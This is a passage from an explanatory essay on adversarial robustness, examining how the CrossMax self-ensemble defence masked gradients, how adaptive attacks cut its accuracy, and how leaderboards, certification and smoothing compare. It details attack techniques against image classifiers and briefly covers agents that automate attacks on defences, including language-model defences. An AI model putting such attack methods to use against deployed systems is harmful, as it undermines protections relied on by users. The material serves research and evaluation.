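Taking the second-highest score could easily mask gradients because it ignores most of the layers, whereas a mean passes gradients to all of them. If masking had caused the robustness, accuracy should have collapsed after the switch to the mean, but it fell only to about 39%. The researchers concluded that accidental masking was very unlikely.

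The table can rule out only one source of masking. Zhang and colleagues found that both the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers masked gradients, and all ten versions presumably kept the same noisy, shifted input. The adversarial training may also have given the network some real robustness, which would have kept accuracy above zero with or without masking. A more direct test would have been to attack the version that uses the mean and then test the CrossMax version on the resulting images, as Jordan did with ten separate networks.

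The 57.81% is itself suspicious, because a similar self-ensemble in the same paper classified 58.93% of clean images correctly, so the attack seems to have had almost no effect. All the figures in the table are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images and a margin of error of about nine points. Even at the bottom of that margin, the attack would have been unusually ineffective.

### Attacks that people can recognise

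The second argument rests on what Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, the idea that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically make changes that people can interpret. Attacks on ordinary networks look like faint noise to people.

One attack on the multi-resolution ResNet152 took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class. It turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, used the white of a cloud as snow on a mountain, and made an elephant green and spiky to turn it into a dinosaur. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. With an ordinary network it produced noise, and with a leading adversarially trained one it produced suggestive patterns.

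The changes to the pear, cloud and elephant could be as large as 128/255, sixteen times the standard limit of 8/255. An attack can substantially change most of an image with changes that large, so we can learn little from these pictures about perturbations within the standard limit.

Interpretable perturbations also don't establish that a network is robust, because robustness depends on all the perturbations within the budget, and an attack may not find the harmful ones. If a network's gradients lead towards broad shapes but not towards harmful fine patterns, an attack that follows them will produce the shapes and miss the patterns. The network will then look both interpretable and robust until someone finds the patterns with a different search method.

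Another experiment in the same paper supports this objection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers together, building the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and adding random shifts and noise while optimising it. The classifiers had no special protection, but the resulting images still looked like the target classes to people, so the recognisable shapes came at least partly from how the attack searched. CrossMax networks have blurred copies, shifts and noise built into their input, so even a simple attack on them searches in a similar way.

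Zhang and colleagues used ME-Net as a counterexample. This earlier defence deletes pixels at random and reconstructs them from the remaining pixels before classifying the image. It was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

### Two checks for masking

Zhang and colleagues used two diagnostics to test whether the attacks had failed because the network was robust or because its gradients were unhelpful.

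One was a plot of the loss surface. Researchers make such a plot by choosing two directions in which to change the image, computing the loss at many points along both, and drawing the loss as a height. A gradient measured at one point on a smooth surface still points uphill some distance away, but on a jagged surface it is accurate only very close to that point, and PGD can take many steps without making progress. Fresh random noise at every point makes the surface more jagged, even if the average loss over many draws of noise rises smoothly.

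The other was a unit test, which in software engineering is a small check with a known answer. Researchers give the attack a problem that is certain to have a solution, so any failure must be due to the attack. Here the test passed only 60% of the time.

If such an attack misses 40% of the adversarial examples that exist, a network with 87% clean accuracy and no robustness would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 35%. This is only an illustration, since real adversarial examples may be harder or easier to find than the ones in the test, but it shows that a respectable score under a weak attack can be very weak evidence of robustness.

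### Averaging over the randomness

Because the defence draws new noise and shifts for each run, a single gradient shows an attacker how to fool the network under only one particular draw, and the next draw may call for different pixel changes. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over K draws r₁ to r_K:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L( f(x + δ, rₖ), y )

This method, often called expectation over transformation, looks for a perturbation that works under most draws. Averaging the gradients preserves what they have in common and tends to cancel the parts specific to each draw.

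Suppose that, at every pixel value, the useful part of the gradient has size 1 and the randomness adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The table shows how often that sign is right and how much one step achieves compared with a step that uses the noise-free gradient.

| Draws averaged | Correct signs | Effect of one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
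| 20 | 81% | 63% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and added a random element that changed with every prediction. Each network was trained at a budget of 2/255. Under ordinary PGD without averaging, the combined classifier kept 64% accuracy, while the networks' mean accuracy was only 30% when they were attacked separately. AutoAttack with averaging lowered the combined classifier's accuracy to 29%. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so averaging may not account for the whole drop.

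Averaging over random draws was not enough on its own against CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's final results already came from AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers, which averages over 20 draws.

### Optimising against a plain mean

The way CrossMax combines layers can also produce a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way under every random draw, and averaging over draws cannot fix this. The attacker can instead optimise the perturbation against a simpler classifier that takes the plain mean of the same layers' scores, then test that perturbation on the real defence.

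A made-up example with five layers and two classes, dog and car, shows why this helps. On a clean image of a dog, the layers' dog scores exceed their car scores by 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. CrossMax normalises the scores and takes the third highest for each class. The table shows how the combined dog-minus-car margin changes as an attack progresses.

| Change to the layers | Layer margins | Mean | CrossMax |
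|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| All margins fall by 0.5 | 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| All margins fall by 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| All margins fall by 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| All margins fall by 3.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Only the last margin falls by 0.5 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When all five margins fall by up to 1, every layer moves closer to a mistake but the CrossMax margin stays at 2, so an attacker following its gradient would see no benefit from a perturbation that was working. The last row is worse for the attacker, because the CrossMax margin rises even though the layer closest to choosing car moves closer still. The second normalisation step subtracts the highest car score from all the car scores, so raising that highest score lowers the others. An attacker following the gradient would therefore make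 the layer closest to choosing car more confident in dog.

The mean falls in every row and reflects the attack's progress against all the layers. Its gradient is the average of the layers' gradients, so it includes every layer. By the time the attack has lowered every margin by 3.5, both rules give the wrong answer. The attacker needed the mean only to find a perturbation that also fools CrossMax.

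A few extreme layers can turn the mean negative while CrossMax still gives the right answer. The step with the misleading gradient also matters only for classes that no layer ranks first, which may be uncommon in a network with 54 predictions of varying quality. An attack on the mean is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, but any successes are valid because the final images are tested on the real defence.

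### From 62% to 11%

On CIFAR-10, the released self-ensemble kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues measured 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and 11.3% under successively stronger attacks. Taking the best of both attacks lowered accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. All these attacks used the standard perturbation budget of 8/255.

These results bear on layer decorrelation. Two or three layers are enough to give the true class the highest possible score, so an attack can succeed only through a tie or by leaving almost no layer with the right answer. Ties may have decided some images, though nobody seems to have reported how many. But for most images, one perturbation within the budget evidently fooled enough layers at once to change the combined prediction. This self-ensemble behaves much more like the made-up network B from the beginning, where a joint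 attack makes every layer wrong, than like network A, where the layers' weaknesses conflict.

The protection largely disappeared once the attacker's loss included all the layers. This fits the toy calculation with random gradients, in which a joint attack weakened only slowly as the number of layers grew.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, so their estimates of the remaining accuracy are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 6% to 19% for CIFAR-10 and 8% to 22% for CIFAR-100. Even at the top of these ranges, the drop in accuracy is large.

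They also attacked single self-ensembles, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the combination of three that reached 71.88%. The attack does not directly refute that figure, but it removes much of the reason to believe it, since the figure came from the same kind of test that had overstated the robustness of the single models. The released models were not obviously weaker than the published ones. They scored 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.12% and 46.29% for the single ResNet152 self-ensembles in the original paper.

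### The error in the first version

The first version of the evaluation, titled *Gradient masking all-at-once*, wrongly reported a robust accuracy close to zero. The attack had often changed the images by far more than the budget allowed. Fort found the mistake when he tried to reproduce the results.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel value within 8/255 of that round's starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. A red value of 120 could therefore rise to 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. When Fort ran the code, the largest change from the original image was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, almost two-thirds of the full pixel range. One of his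 examples has a change of 83/255 and is visibly covered in noise.

Comparing each finished image with the original would have exposed the error at once. This check is easy to forget because the PGD function itself contained the right limit.

Fort traced the problem shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Jie Zhang agreed with his diagnosis by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The corrected paper has a more neutral title and three more authors: Christian Schlarmann, and Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who developed AutoAttack. Its figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from attacks within the budget, so it no longer claims that almost no robustness remained, but the defence still lost most of its apparent accuracy.

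In his January 2025 note, Fort objected that the first evaluation had used a simplified demonstration model. He attacked a version with all 54 layers and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not conflict much with 13.6%, because the models were different, the range around 13.6% extends to about 22%, and a stronger attack might have lowered his figure. Fort's figure is also far below the 46.29% that the original paper reported for a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble.

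Fort also objected that some successful attacks may have changed what the image shows. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he presented two images altered within the standard budget, along with a short list of possible classes. The network had labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with those labels. He argued that such cases should perhaps not count as failures.

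Two examples cannot show how common this is. The note does not report how people labelled the unaltered images from the same list, and small CIFAR photographs can be ambiguous even without an attack. The best adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench correctly classifies almost 74% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, which suggests that perturbations of 8/255 seldom change which object an image shows. Ambiguous images might account for a few percentage points of the drop, but probably not for fifty.

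### Other classifiers that masked their gradients

Before CrossMax, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found a similar problem in ensembles whose members were trained to resist transferred attacks. Tests with leading attacks greatly overestimated these ensembles' robustness, partly because the ensembles were unusually difficult for gradient-based attacks.

Boytsov and colleagues produced an extreme case with much simpler parts. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before a trained classifier. A shortcut connection carried the image around the denoising layers, so the front end's output stayed almost identical to its input. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around one millionth. Nothing in the design looked likely to hide gradients, and shortcut connections usually help gradients flow.

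The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 8/255, when the classifier behind the front end was already adversarially trained at 2/255. The randomised ensemble contains three such models.

| Attack | Single model | Randomised ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
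| Attack that bypasses the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The last attack relies on the front end barely changing the image. The attacker makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passes them through the whole model. As in the attack that replaces CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers, the attacker removes the part that spoils the gradient, optimises against what is left and tests the result on the complete defence.

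The difference between the two columns shows why randomness makes evaluation harder. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, exposed most of the single model's weakness but had almost no effect on the ensemble. AutoAttack's standard version for randomised classifiers leaves out Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it. The final tests of CrossMax also left it out.

For models with the front end, accuracy also declined slowly as the attack budget grew, and it did not reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel value by the full range. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of masking.

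CrossMax and the front end are also both trained briefly with a very small learning rate. Such training may leave the original classifier's weaknesses in place while making its gradients less useful to an attacker. This is only a guess, because the two methods differ greatly in other respects, but it could be tested by running the adaptive attack on CrossMax networks trained at different learning rates.

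Masking can occur without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, using two losses. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on 1,000 images.

| Budget | Cross-entropy loss | Loss based on the gap between scores |
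|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

When the attack used the cross-entropy, the network appeared to become more robust as the attacker's budget grew, which cannot happen in a sound test. This happened because the network was often so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy was rounded to zero. For one image, its scores for "marked" and "blank" were 49.2 and −48.6. The difference between the raw scores still had a usable gradient, and an attack based on it fooled the network on every image at every budget tested. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe this in classifiers without a defence.

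No single change to the attack would have worked in all these cases. The ballot networks required only a different loss, but attackers had to bypass the front end, and for CrossMax they had to account for both its randomness and its combination rule.

### Automating the evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Language models that write and run code have since made this less certain.

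An experienced person can evaluate a defence quickly. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said that he could judge a new image defence "in two days". He gave the example of a defence from a leading security conference. The developers' own attack was supposed to increase the loss, but it raised accuracy on the sample to 100%, which made no sense for an attack. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead, and accuracy fell to 5%.

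*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do such work alone. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, including the one on CrossMax, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to produce adversarial examples within the budget. It succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half the clean level. A CrossMax model with 87% clean accuracy would therefore count as broken below 43.5%. AutoAttack would have failed, but the third of the six CIFAR-10 results above, 32.6%, would have been low enough.

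Their agent worked in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real research code in the March 2025 version, it completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations. Many attempts failed on ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. In one case, the agent got past a non-differentiable operation by inventing a gradient that added up the pixels.

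The agent never found the right fix for gradient masking, where a gradient exists but does not lead to adversarial examples. This was the difficulty in attacking CrossMax. Giving the models a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not significantly help.

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later in 2025, reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. A perfect score is not possible, because some of the defences are robust. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, has 85% clean accuracy in the benchmark, and even the strongest attacks leave it with more than half of that accuracy. The 37% therefore understates the share of breakable defences that the agents broke. The figure is also for models from 2025, and newer models are much better.

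More recent work has focused on attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated adaptive attacks on ten defences for language-model agents and found that some still gave protection. Agents can now invent attacks as well as run known ones, at least where a program can score each attempt. Image classifiers easily meet that condition, because a program can count the misclassified images and measure the perturbations.

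Human attackers may still find what an automatic search misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 language-model defences and recommends including human attackers in any thorough evaluation. But for an image defence like CrossMax, an agent that ran the standard repairs and measured every perturbation against the original image could have caught both the masking in the defence and the error in the first attack on it.

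## How much robustness remains without adversarial training

Under adaptive attack, the CrossMax self-ensemble kept about 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks usually keep much more. The table compares them at a budget of 8/255, with figures from Zhang and colleagues for the self-ensemble and from RobustBench, as of April 2026, for the others.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
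|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, self-ensemble | Clean images with noise and blurred copies | 88.9% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Fast adversarial training | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training as in 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
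| CIFAR-100, self-ensemble | Clean images with noise and blurred copies | 64.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial training, lowest-ranked entry | 53.83% | 18.95% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Making a network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat, but the leading networks beat the self-ensemble on both robust and clean accuracy. They also had far more training data. The PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is a fairer comparison because it is much smaller than the self-ensemble's ResNet152. It has four times the self-ensemble's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower.

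On CIFAR-100, the self-ensemble's result is close to that of the lowest-ranked entry. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so the difference of about five points could be due to chance.

### The leaderboard since 2024

The networks that led both CIFAR leaderboards in August 2024, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their defence with them, still led in April 2026. Bunzel counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in July 2026, as many as in April, and the newest dated from 2024. The leaders may therefore be unchanged only because researchers have stopped submitting models.

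The leading scores have held up well. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's accuracy by just 0.01 points, from 42.67% to 42.66%.

MeanSparse adds an operator to a network that has already had adversarial training. It appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which Bunzel still lists as the highest score. But accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack that used an approximation of the operator to compute gradients. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, then a fall to 42.25%. As with CrossMax, the apparent gain disappeared once the attacker accounted for the added part, but these networks kept nearly all the robustness they had from adversarial training.

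### What the leading scores cost

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the CIFAR-10 leader. They attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

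Fort and Lakshminarayanan finetuned their network on 50,000 images for 13 to 20 epochs, so it processed 500 to 800 times fewer images, even before counting the attack steps. If we leave out the ImageNet pretraining, this supports Fort's claim that the method uses much less compute.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best undefended model. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 21.21 points. Combining networks can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, third on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, mixes the predictions of a standard network and an adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, about eight points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than a point below the leader's.

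To find out how far more compute could raise robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic data, one of them simplifies to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss, which here combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same.

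The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading model needed. Such a long extrapolation could be wrong by a large factor. Still, they conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures rather than scale alone.

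They also investigated why accuracy might level off below 100%. Under AutoAttack, the leading network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

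Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the test set, invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding these images raises the leader's robust accuracy to 79.49%. At that rate, Fort's similar objection to the attacks on CrossMax could explain only a small part of the drop in CrossMax's accuracy. However, three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and attacks on a less robust network may produce a different share of invalid images.

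### Jabary's test of "zero-cost robustness"

In a January 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zürich and TU Wien, Jabary examined whether the self-ensemble could match the best robustness without the extra computation of adversarial training. Jabary called this "zero-cost robustness".

Of the eight training configurations, the one that combined all three additions (noise, shuffled resolutions and light adversarial training with FGSM) consistently gave the best results. For the main tests, Jabary therefore compared a network trained with all three to one trained with none. He attacked both with FGSM and PGD, targeting single layers, layers 20, 30 and 35 together, or the whole ensemble.

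When PGD attacks targeted the final or intermediate layers, accuracy could drop close to zero without the additions but fell only slightly with them. Jabary concluded that self-ensembling could not reach state-of-the-art robustness without adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this conclusion, but Jabary's main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The network without adversarial training also lacked the noise and shifts that Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered essential, so it was not quite the defence they proposed. Jabary's preliminary tests included networks with noise and no adversarial training, but used FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD.

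The good results with all three additions are also uncertain. Jabary found that attacks on the ensemble itself were "generally ineffective". These attacks directly try to change the ensemble's prediction, so they should be the most effective against it. Their failure may be a sign of gradient masking, especially if they computed gradients through CrossMax.

Jabary also covered the images with coloured triangles, which were clearly visible and not limited to 8/255. The network without the additions was more accurate at low opacity, but the network with all three became the more accurate one somewhere between an opacity of 32 and 64 on a scale of 255. Gradient masking can't explain this result because the triangles were fixed patterns that did not depend on the network's gradients. Because they were fixed, they are also a much weaker test than an attack that searches for each image's worst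 perturbation.

A plain backbone trained on the same triangles reached almost 80% accuracy and beat the self-ensemble, but it resisted only the patterns it had seen. The self-ensemble was about equally robust to all the patterns.

### Adding one-step adversarial training

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined their method with adversarial training by repeating the finetuning using only images they had altered with a single FGSM step at 8/255. The table shows accuracy without and then with this training, both as they reported it and under the attack based on gaps between class scores.

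| Dataset and classifier | Reported robust accuracy | Score-gap attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, backbone | 41.44 → 46.88% | 21.88 → 32.03% |
| CIFAR-10, self-ensemble | 53.12 → 67.94% | 43.75 → 54.69% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 71.88 → 78.13% | 68.75 → 72.65% |
| CIFAR-100, backbone | 25.00 → 37.50% | 13.28 → 22.66% |
| CIFAR-100, self-ensemble | 46.29 → 47.85% | 30.08 → 33.98% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 48.16 → 51.28% | 37.32 → 43.04% |

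Accuracy rose in every row, but clean accuracy for the three self-ensembles fell from 90.20% to 87.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.71% to 61.17% on CIFAR-100.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed leads over the best RobustBench models of about five points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, based on their results of 78.13% and 51.28%. Under the score-gap attack, their result is a point below the leader on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point above it on CIFAR-100. The 78.13% also comes from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about seven points either way.

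Zhang and colleagues did not attack these versions because the models and their training code were not public. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested them with an adaptive attack. Some of the robustness could well be real, since fast adversarial training gives even a small network 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the figures come from the same kind of test that overstated the original self-ensemble's robustness by about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

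The random noise may also have weakened the adversarial training. FGSM takes a single step using the gradient from one draw of noise. In the earlier made-up example, such a step achieved only 16% as much as a step along the noise-free gradient. If something similar happened here, the network trained on weak adversarial examples and may have learned to resist only weak attacks.

### Whether adversarial training can scale

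Fort and Lakshminarayanan call adversarial training a "brute force" method, and Fort doubted that it could scale to larger images and more classes. They argued that their own approach would scale better, citing reported results that compared more favourably with those of the leading methods on CIFAR-100 than on the easier CIFAR-10.

Fort's concern about cost is reasonable. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, but the top models were often very large and came from industrial labs with big computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast also suggests that scale alone will not be enough.

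The evidence for his alternative is much weaker. Under adaptive attack, the self-ensemble's robust accuracy was 63 percentage points below the leader's on CIFAR-10 and 29 points below on CIFAR-100. It reached 15% of the leader's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, so it still did relatively better on the harder dataset. But two datasets with 100 test images each can't establish a trend.

Adversarial training has also worked on larger images. Bunzel lists 30 robust ImageNet models with an average robust accuracy of 46.69% and an average clean accuracy of 73.12%. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR, so the task was easier in that respect. But Fort expected adversarial training to struggle on datasets like ImageNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan left testing their own defence on ImageNet to future work.

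Zhang and colleagues write that all defences supported only by experiments have been broken, except those based on adversarial training. The bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard largely fits this description. The last four defended models, whose methods include clustering and restricting the network's hidden space, have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%.

The same leaderboard has at least one partial exception, a ResNet-18 with 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% robust accuracy. Its developers trained it with a penalty on the curvature of the loss instead of on adversarial examples. The penalty compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away, in the direction that raises the loss. This method is closely related to adversarial training, but the result shows that a network can gain substantial robustness without learning from attacked images and their labels.

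### Methods that give a guarantee

Certification and randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness without adversarial training. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

Certification computes limits on how far perturbations within a given budget can move a network's scores. One way is to track the lowest and highest possible values of every activation. If a score is 2a − b, and a can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

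These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, partly because the calculation ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same pixels. The network therefore needs special training to keep them narrow, which lowers its accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer certified network from 2020 with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. This small network's guaranteed accuracy is higher than the CrossMax self-ensemble's accuracy under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

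Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, for instance 1,000, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class comes up with probability p, which must be above one half. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because p has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies.

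If all 1,000 predictions agree, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 2.46σ. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. With pixel values from 0 to 1, guaranteeing robustness to it would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.71, which would obscure most of a small image.

CrossMax also adds noise, but it classifies an image in a single run and offers no such guarantee. With noise of 0.2, the higher of the two levels that Fort and Lakshminarayanan give, 1,000 unanimous predictions would guarantee robustness only to perturbations of length up to 0.49, and would take 1,000 times as much computation as one run.

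### Newer ensembles

Researchers continue to develop ensembles whose members have different weaknesses. In *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) transform the training data so that each network relies on different fragile features, which should make an attack on one less likely to fool the others. They report significantly higher robust accuracy than most existing ensemble methods, with little loss of clean accuracy. The decisive test for such an ensemble is an adaptive attack on all its members at once.
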